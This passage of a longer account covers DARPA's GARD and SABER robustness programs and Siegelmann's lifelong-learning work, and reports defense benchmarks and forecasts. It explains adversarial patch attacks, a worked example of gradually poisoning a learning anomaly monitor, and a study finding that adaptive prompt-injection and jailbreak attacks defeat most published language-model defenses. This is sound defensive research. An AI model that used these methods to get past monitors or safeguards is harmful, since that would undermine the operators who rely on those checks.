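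Patches need a different kind of certificate. One approach classifies many small regions of an image separately and takes the most common answer. A patch of known size can touch only a limited number of regions, so it cannot change the result if that answer leads the runner-up by more than twice that number. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a guaranteed correct answer against any 5-by-5-pixel patch for 60 percent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard image set. These images are 32 by 32 pixels, so such a patch covers about 2.4 percent of each one.

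### GARD's objectives, teams and tools

DARPA set GARD three objectives: a theory of what makes machine learning vulnerable, defenses that work against broad classes of attack, and a testbed for evaluating those defenses in realistic scenarios. It planned 48 months of work in three phases, starting with single sensors and ending with combinations such as video and sound. DARPA barred the organization that built the testbed from also building defenses, so that no organization would evaluate its own.

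The main measure of success was the share of lost accuracy that a defense restored:

(M − P)/(N − P)

N is the model's accuracy without an attack, P its accuracy under attack with no defense, and M its accuracy under attack with the new defense. The target rose from 0.3 in the first phase to 0.95 in the last. DARPA also wanted new defenses to restore 3 times as much accuracy as existing ones for images, and 100 times as much for sound and video. Since no defense can be expected to restore more than all the lost accuracy, the factor of 100 was achievable only if the existing defense restored 1 percent or less.

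The rules on attacks were a more important weakness. GARD was to rely exclusively on published attacks, and DARPA did not allow the defense teams to develop new ones. But a published attack could not have been designed for a new defense. The testbed team could adapt known attacks to GARD's scenarios, so the value of the tests depended heavily on how well it adapted them.

Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams, with Intel as prime contractor. They proposed checking whether the objects a detector reports are coherent in space, time and meaning. For example, if a pedestrian appears in one video frame but not the next, something is probably wrong. An attacker would then have to fool the detector consistently, which is harder than fooling it once.

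In December 2021 the program released a set of public tools (DARPA, 2021). The testbed, Armory, lets researchers run defenses against known attacks under repeatable conditions. It draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing software library that GARD's researchers extended. The release also included APRICOT, a dataset of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in real places. Google Research contributed deliberately broken defenses so that researchers could practice finding the flaws.

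These practice defenses may have been one of GARD's most useful contributions, since so many designers had overestimated how well their own defenses worked. They could help researchers find out sooner that a defense was weak, but they could not improve it.

### A defense that covers the patch

Liu and colleagues developed Segment and Complete, a defense against adversarial patches, with GARD funding. It finds the patch in an image, blacks it out, and passes the rest of the image to an ordinary object detector, which needs no retraining.

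Liu and colleagues trained a neural network, partly on patches designed to fool it, to mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. A second step allows for mistakes by blacking out every square of the expected sizes that matches the marked pixels closely enough. If the network's errors stay below a set fraction of the patch's area, this step provably covers the whole patch. The proof does not show that the errors will stay that low, so the defense as a whole has no certificate.

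Against an adaptive attack with a 100-by-100 patch, the defended detector scored 44.0 mAP, compared with 18.6 for adversarial training and 14.4 for no defense. By DARPA's measure, the defense recovered 86 percent of the score lost to the attack, or (44.0 − 14.4)/(49.0 − 14.4). On overhead images, it recovered 77 percent. Both results exceed the 70 percent target for GARD's second phase but fall short of the 95 percent target for its third. Most of the improvement came from training the first network on patches designed to fool it, which raised the score from 18.7 to 40.5.

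The evidence from printed patches is much thinner. In a test on just 138 APRICOT photographs, the defense cut the number of successful attacks from 11 to 3, or from 7.97 to 2.17 percent. The patches had been made to fool other detectors and rarely worked on this one even without a defense.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), Zheng, Sun and colleagues tested Segment and Complete and other defenses on a far wider range of patches, including some that look like natural pictures. Their main test measured how well 11 detectors could find people wearing or carrying patches designed to hide them. The average score was 30.7 out of 100 without a defense, 60.9 with Segment and Complete, and 76.5 with the best defense, NutNet. Segment and Complete was the fastest of the nine defenses compared but ranked sixth on average score. With one detector, it scored only 20.6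 against the most damaging attack.

Image defenses had improved considerably by 2025, but the patches in that comparison targeted only the detectors. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could still "substantially bypass existing defenses".

Defenses for language models had the same trouble. Attackers may write prompts that lead a model to ignore its rules, or hide instructions in a web page that it reads. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses against such attacks. Attacks tuned to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

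### From GARD to SABER

Siegelmann left DARPA in 2020, and Bruce Draper of Colorado State University took over GARD. Siegelmann had illustrated the danger with a tank covered in tiny pictures of cows, which a vision system mistakes for a herd. Draper was less alarmed, and told Communications of the ACM that nothing had yet happened that gave him nightmares. He thought there might be "no silver bullet" and wanted at least to make such systems very difficult to fool, a more modest and defensible goal than making them impossible to fool.

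DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025 because the program was ending. At an event in March 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said that some of GARD's tools had gone to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which spreads the use of AI across the Defense Department. In CSIS's transcript of the event, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), he says the tools "can be customized" for military needs. The handover of these research tools does not establish that they protect systems in the field.

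GARD did not cover military systems. In 2025 DARPA took them up in a 24-month program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). SABER continues GARD's line of work from the attacker's side, though DARPA has not presented it as GARD's formal successor. It aims to build a red team, a group that attacks a system, with permission, to expose its weaknesses. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes two planned exercises, in which the team would try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle and make a drone fail its mission. The team can combine physical objects, adversarial inputs, hacking and electronic warfare.

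SABER set out to address gaps that GARD had left. Bastian, the program's manager, told prospective bidders that the military was already using AI on the battlefield without knowing the risks, and that no adequate tools existed for testing it under operational conditions. DARPA's *SABER* adds that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in such conditions. In 2019 Siegelmann had warned of "the chaos that could ensue in the near future" as attacks matured, but six years later DARPA still did not know how serious the danger was on a battlefield.

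DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million SABER contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In answers to bidders' questions, DARPA (2025) excluded language models from the exercises, so SABER will not test how secure they are.

### Learning as a defense and a weakness

Siegelmann's comparison with the immune system suggests that a machine should become harder to fool as it faces more attacks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan tried this with DARPA funding. In *RAILS*, they imitated how B cells, the immune cells that make antibodies, multiply and mutate until they fit an intruder.

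For every new image, their system finds the most similar training images in each class. It then mixes and mutates them over several generations, favoring the copies closest to the new image. The system classifies the image by a vote among the closest 5 percent. It can also store a larger group of fairly close copies as a memory for later attacks.

On CIFAR-10, the system classified 52.0 percent of images correctly under a PGD attack, compared with 32.6 percent for a network with adversarial training. However, accuracy on unaltered images dropped from 87.3 to 82 percent. When Wang and colleagues attacked the search for similar images, the system's accuracy fell to 45.5 percent.

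Almost none of this came from memory. In a separate test on handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues added 3,000 stored examples to the training data of a simpler classifier, and its accuracy under attack rose from 68.3 to 70.6 percent. They ran only one round of learning, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would build up over a long series of attacks, as Siegelmann's comparison implies it would.

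A system that keeps learning while in use also gives attackers a new target, the data it learns from. Corrupting that data is called poisoning. In Siegelmann's example, an attacker adds distinctive glasses, almost too faint to see, to pictures of Wonder Woman. A system that learns from those pictures then identifies anyone wearing such glasses as Wonder Woman.

An attacker can poison a continuously learning system in small steps. For example, a monitor might accept any reading within 1 of its current average, then move the average a tenth of the way toward that reading. The average starts at 0, and the attacker wants the monitor to accept a reading of 6. If the average stayed fixed, the monitor would always reject 6. But the attacker can send 1, then 1.1, then 1.2, and so on, each just close enough to the current average to be accepted. After 50 such readings the average is 5, and the monitor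 accepts 6.

Genuine readings can prevent this if there are enough of them. If genuine readings of 0 alternate with the attacker's, the average never exceeds 1. But if the attacker sends two readings for every genuine one, the average passes 1 in the seventh round. The monitor then rejects the genuine readings as abnormal, so they can no longer bring the average back down.

The defender could limit how far the average can move from its starting point, but the monitor then could not follow real changes beyond that limit. A better protection is to learn only from examples whose labels the attacker cannot control. The Michigan system partly does this, because its memories are altered copies of training images that keep their original labels. An attacker can influence which copies it stores, but cannot simply teach it that a stop sign is a speed limit sign.

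Siegelmann has proposed active learning, in which the system chooses its own questions instead of accepting whatever examples users supply. That would take away some of the attacker's control if someone trustworthy answers the questions, but a car on the road often has no such person to ask.

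## The return to UMass and the results of lifelong learning, 2020 to 2026

Siegelmann returned to her laboratory at UMass Amherst in 2020. DARPA gave her its Meritorious Public Service Medal, which UMass Amherst calls the Army's third-highest civilian honor. DARPA credited her with work on L2M, GARD and a system that gives patients insulin and dextrose to keep their glucose at safe levels. She had also run Cooperative Secure Learning, a program on sharing information through AI platforms without revealing private data, according to UMass Amherst's *Hava Siegelmann*. bepress' *Hava Siegelmann* lists a later post as adjunct professor and senior research advisor at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi.

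When she returned, Siegelmann told UMass that L2M had "demonstrated actual learning – something never done before". She predicted that within five years most AI would be of the L2M kind or contain parts of it. The program's published results are more modest than the first claim, and most of them come from simulators and standard image sets.

### Rehearsing without stored data

One of the best-known results, a form of replay that needs no stored examples, comes from *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020). The paper studies networks that learn new categories a few at a time. A network that learns to tell cats from dogs, and later cows from horses, should then be able to tell a cat from a cow, although it never trained on the two together. Methods that protect the weights important for earlier tasks failed at this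 even with handwritten digits.

Replay solves the digit problem, but storing old examples takes up space and may breach privacy. A network can instead generate its own examples. Earlier versions of this idea generated whole pictures, which were too poor to be useful when the originals were natural photographs. The new version generates the network's internal representations instead:

1. The researchers train the early layers on a separate set of photographs and freeze them. These layers turn each image into a list of features.
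2. The remaining layers learn the first group of classes. They also learn to compress the features into a short code and to rebuild the features from it through feedback connections. Each class has its own region of codes.
3. When a new group arrives, the network picks codes from the regions of old classes and runs them backward. This produces features typical of an old class, with no picture involved. A different random set of units is inactive for each class, which helps to keep the classes apart.
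4. The network, as it stood before the new group arrived, gives each generated example a probability for every old class. This is safer than a single label, because some of the examples are ambiguous.
5. The network trains on the new images and the generated examples together, then repeats the process for the next group.

The number of generated examples per training step stays the same however many classes the network has learned. With handwritten digits, one generated example for every 128 new ones was enough to beat every method without replay. Van de Ven and colleagues say this is because keeping a skill is much easier than acquiring it. When they reset the network's weights before each task, so that it had to relearn everything, a little replay was no longer enough.

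Their main test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of things, split into ten groups of ten kinds. After learning the last group, the network classified 34.4 percent of test images correctly, with help from a second method that discourages changes to important weights. Guessing would score 1 percent, and a network that retained only the last group could score at most 10. No other method was known to do better without storing data, but a network trained on all the classes together scored higher. The combined method scored 90.4 percent on an easier test of 100 tasks, each of which scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits differently.

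Although the method is meant to let AI keep learning, its early layers are frozen. Van de Ven and colleagues acknowledge that this probably limits the network's ability to learn images unlike those it started with. The benchmark was still in use in 2026, when *Continual learning of multiple cognitive functions with a brain-inspired temporal development mechanism* compared methods on CIFAR-100 in ten steps.

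Siegelmann was the last author of a 2022 review by many of L2M's researchers, Kudithipudi, Aguilar-Simon and colleagues, in *Biological underpinnings for lifelong learning machines*. They called lifelong learning "to a large extent unsolved" and described many of the biologically inspired methods as small demonstrations of single features, still in their infancy. The features they wanted to see together were:

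- transfer to new tasks
- resistance to forgetting
- use of similarities between tasks
- learning without being told which task is current
- tolerance of noise
- economy with memory and computing power

They also called for realistic test environments. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that L2M had done something entirely new, especially since the review cites a 2010 design for a "never-ending" language learner.

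### Five systems and five metrics

L2M's own evaluation was closer to the review's recommendations. In *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, Baker, New and colleagues (2023) tested five systems, each in its own simulated environment. Each system's "lifetime" alternated between periods of learning one task and tests on all the tasks. Its weights could change only during the learning periods.

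Five metrics summarized each lifetime:

- **Performance maintenance** is the average difference between a task's score in later tests and its score just after the system last trained on it. The threshold is 0, and a negative value means forgetting.
- **Forward transfer** is the score on a task the system has not yet trained on, after learning another task, divided by the score before. The threshold is 1.
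- **Backward transfer** is the same ratio for a task the system has already learned. If learning task B lowers the score on task A from 50 to 45, backward transfer is 0.9.
- **Relative performance** is the system's total score during training on a task, divided by the total for a "single-task expert", a system that trains on that task alone for equally long. The threshold is again 1.
- **Sample efficiency** compares how high the two systems' scores peak and how soon. A system that reaches the expert's peak with half the experience scores 2, and the threshold is 1.

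The table gives average results for one main configuration of each system.

| Team and simulated task | Maintenance | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Relative performance | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| University of Pennsylvania: robot searching homes | 4.4 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Teledyne: drone identifying vehicles and traffic signs | 0.56 | 11.69 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
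| HRL Laboratories: driving | −0.24 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 |
| Argonne: exploring an open world | −4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| SRI: playing StarCraft II | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 16.18 |

The systems were much better at using old skills to get started on new tasks than at keeping the old skills intact. Of the 18 configurations Baker and colleagues counted, including early versions and variants, 13 met the threshold for forward transfer and only 3 met the one for maintenance. Across all five metrics, they report 52 of 90 thresholds met in one place and 45 of 85 in another, both somewhat more than half.

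Even slight forgetting fails the maintenance threshold, and Baker and colleagues say that their standard can penalize a system too heavily. The transfer figures can be misleadingly high, because a rise from 2 points to 20 counts as tenfold transfer even if the system is still bad at the task.

SRI's StarCraft system used replay of internal representations, as van de Ven and colleagues had. Its average maintenance score of −3.05 was hardly better than the −3.41 of an ordinary learner with no protection against forgetting. Adding a detector that triggered replay when the task changed raised an earlier version's average from −5.68 to −0.53. Scores varied widely between lifetimes, but the result suggests that the timing of replay matters as well as the method.

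### The driving system and the household robot

HRL's driving system was STELLAR, the "Super Turing" architecture, named after Siegelmann's theory. DARPA slides on L2M, credited to her, compare the combination of fixed programs and lifelong learning to the way the brain "combines Turing and Super-Turing". STELLAR had eleven components, several designed to prevent forgetting. It learned to drive a car, a motorcycle, and a motorcycle in the opposite lane, with two variants of each task. The motorcycle's camera pointed 45 degrees to the side, so the system had to adapt to a different view as well as a different vehicle.

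Over 33 lifetimes in which each task variant came up once, STELLAR's relative performance was 2.49. The metric adds up scores over all of training, so a system that starts well thanks to earlier tasks gets credit for every early drive. A score of 2.49 therefore doesn't mean that STELLAR ended up driving two and a half times as well as the experts, but it is good evidence that experience with one vehicle helped with another.

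Maintenance averaged −0.24, but it varied so much between lifetimes that the average cannot be distinguished from zero. In 30 further lifetimes, the tasks came back in shorter blocks and in a changing order, as they might on real roads. Maintenance fell to −2.21, a small but statistically significant loss.

HRL suspected that STELLAR was protecting its old weights too strongly. In 15 lifetimes with recurring tasks, the team cut the strength of one protection mechanism to a tenth:

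| Metric | Full protection | One tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | −2.73 | 0.26 |
| Forward transfer | 9.96 | 9.52 |
| Backward transfer | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| Relative performance | 1.57 | 2.07 |
| Sample efficiency | 7.07 | 3.23 |

Average maintenance improved with weaker protection, which would normally be expected to cause more forgetting. According to HRL, the system had barely learned a task when its first short block ended, so strong protection preserved poor weights and interfered when the task returned. Weakening the protection also cut sample efficiency by more than half. The gain in relative performance and the loss in sample efficiency were statistically significant, but the gain in maintenance was borderline, so the experiment shows a trade-off without establishing the best setting.

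The University of Pennsylvania's robot improved the most. It had to use a camera on its head to find objects such as chairs and sinks in simulated homes. The first version gave the robot an extra internal reward meant to help it reuse knowledge, but the robot forgot badly, with a maintenance score of −60.1. Switching to a method that builds the weights for each task out of shared components raised the score to −14.0, and further tuning for this metric raised it to 4.4.

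The robot's relative performance was still only 0.88, meaning it scored 12 percent less during training than separate experts did. With only three tasks, a designer could avoid forgetting by training a separate network for each, provided the robot knew which one to use. Lifelong learning would be more useful with hundreds of tasks, especially if they had much in common, but the evaluation did not test that many.

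Baker and colleagues name scalability as one of three conditions for lifelong learning, but they chose not to measure the computing resources that the systems used. Their evaluation therefore could not test Siegelmann's claim that retraining offline does not scale. They tried to measure how quickly a system recovers after a drop in performance, but gave up because the scores were noisy and some systems never recovered.

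The most serious omission from the five metrics is safety and monitoring. This was one of L2M's five core capabilities, and Siegelmann had presented the program as an answer to AI's safety problem. STELLAR lost points for collisions and had two components meant to make adaptation safer. But its score also rewarded speed and distance, so a higher score could hide an increase in crashes. Separate counts of collisions during learning and of how often the safeguards stepped in would have been much more informative.

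### Two forecasts

In March 2019, when DARPA publicized the walking leg, Siegelmann said that fixed methods "will quickly give way" to systems that learn in the field. She said self-driving cars need this ability to become truly functional.

Her own later statements count against the forecast. She wrote in the abstract for an October 2022 seminar, on World Wide's *DARPA* page, that AI in devices such as robots and satellites was still frozen once deployed. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reported in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that developers still almost always train deep networks first and then keep the weights fixed in use. In 2026, UMass Amherst's *Next-Gen AI Can Learn Continuously* described learning in real time, "rather than only during a fixed training phase", as a goal of Siegelmann's laboratory.

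In 2025 and 2026, the main commercial chatbots generally ran on fixed weights until the company released a new version. They adapted to a user by taking in longer texts, searching documents, and saving notes from earlier conversations. If a chatbot recalled an allergy that a user had mentioned a month earlier, it was usually because software had stored a sentence about the allergy and added it to the model's input.

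Developers of self-driving cars usually retrain their models centrally and update the whole fleet, though they disclose too little to rule out exceptions. By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities without a driver, within mapped areas and with remote staff available to help. Cars could evidently become useful without each one learning separately on the road.

Fixed methods survived partly because networks can lose the ability to learn, as well as what they have learned. Dohare and colleagues trained standard networks on long series of tasks and found that the networks gradually got worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than a shallow network. Resetting a small share of little-used units at regular intervals prevented the decline. Simply continuing to train a network would not solve this problem, and L2M's lifetimes of a few tasks were too short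 to reveal much about it.

Retraining also turned out to be more manageable than Siegelmann's argument implied, though she was right that the amount of computation can grow quickly. If each new situation adds one batch of data and engineers retrain on all the data each time, 100 batches require 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 units of training. If they instead use rehearsal, adding one batch's worth of old examples to each new batch, they need only 200. *Spiking Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Steering Angle Regression*, a 2026 study, found that rehearsal used 65 percent less energy than naive retraining on a steering task.

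If engineers instead retrain only after every ten batches, the total falls to 10 + 20 + … + 100 = 550 units. Rehearsal still takes fewer units, but by a factor of less than 3 instead of 25.

Siegelmann forecast in 2020 that within five years AI would mainly be of the L2M kind or incorporate its components. The first part was wrong, and the second is hard to judge because it depends on what counts as an L2M component. If ordinary replay counts, many systems contain one, but the forecast was then largely true before Siegelmann made it. Van de Ven and colleagues wrote in 2020 that replay of stored experiences was already widely used in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards. If only methods developed in L2M count, there is no public evidence that most AI systems contain them. UMass reported in 2020 that some L2M improvements were going into real-world systems, but did not name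 any.

Siegelmann's recent theoretical work has moved toward networks that could run on practical hardware. Her 2021 paper, *Turing completeness of bounded-precision recurrent neural networks*, addresses the old objection that Turing-complete recurrent networks need unlimited precision. Its networks add memory units as needed instead of packing ever more digits into one activation. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) cites the paper.

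*Turing universal neural networks do not require global clocks* (Siegelmann, Siegelmann, Chung and colleagues, 2026) removed another assumption of the 1992 model, that all units update at the same time. Updating only the units needed at each step could save a lot of energy. UMass Amherst's headline said that such AI "Can Learn Continuously", but according to the article, the team is still working to expand that ability. The title refers to universality in Turing's sense, which ordinary computers already have, and not to computation beyond it.

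### Learning outside the weights

Whether the forecasts failed completely depends partly on whether a frozen model with a lasting memory is a lifelong learner. The best argument that it is comes from L2M's evaluators, Baker and colleagues, who treated each system as a black box and held that lifelong learning is a property of the whole system rather than of any one component. A programming agent might write down why a repair failed, read the note a week later, and avoid the mistake in a different project. It would have improved through experience and transferred a lesson to a new task. New notes need not overwrite old ones, so it would also avoid the usual cause of catastrophic forgetting.

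Research on people gives this view some support. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) describes a study led by Jake Russin, who compared flexible learning with slow, incremental learning in an AI system. Technology Networks' *Humans and AI Blend Two Types of Learning* explains that the flexible kind is "in-context" learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its current input. Russin's team found that the two kinds of learning interact much as working memory and long-term memory do in humans.

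The same comparison also supports the opposing view, because people do not keep a skill such as riding a motorcycle in working memory. A note such as "brake earlier on ice" may help a system that plans in words, but it will not necessarily improve a steering network that must react many times a second. In principle, a network with fixed weights can run any learning algorithm, but training must already have produced one that suits the new skill. A growing collection of notes also needs ever more storage, a problem that Kudithipudi and colleagues raised about systems that record everything. The model must then find the right note among thousands, and failing to find it has the same effect as forgetting the skill.

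Some research models fall between the two views. One is MesaNet, a design based on "test-time training", whose 2025 paper is listed in the *'RNN' directory*, an online bibliography. In these designs, part of the network adjusts a small set of internal weights as it reads. The changes normally last only for the current text, so they are closer to working memory than to a lasting skill.

It seems reasonable to count a system as a lifelong learner if its memory persists and measurably improves its work on later tasks, wherever the memory is kept. Researchers could test this with L2M's metrics by giving one agent a long series of tasks, letting it keep its notes, and comparing it on each task with a fresh agent that had practiced only that task. Good results would show that AI can learn in the field, as Siegelmann wanted, but they would also undercut her case against frozen models, since the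 weights would not have changed.
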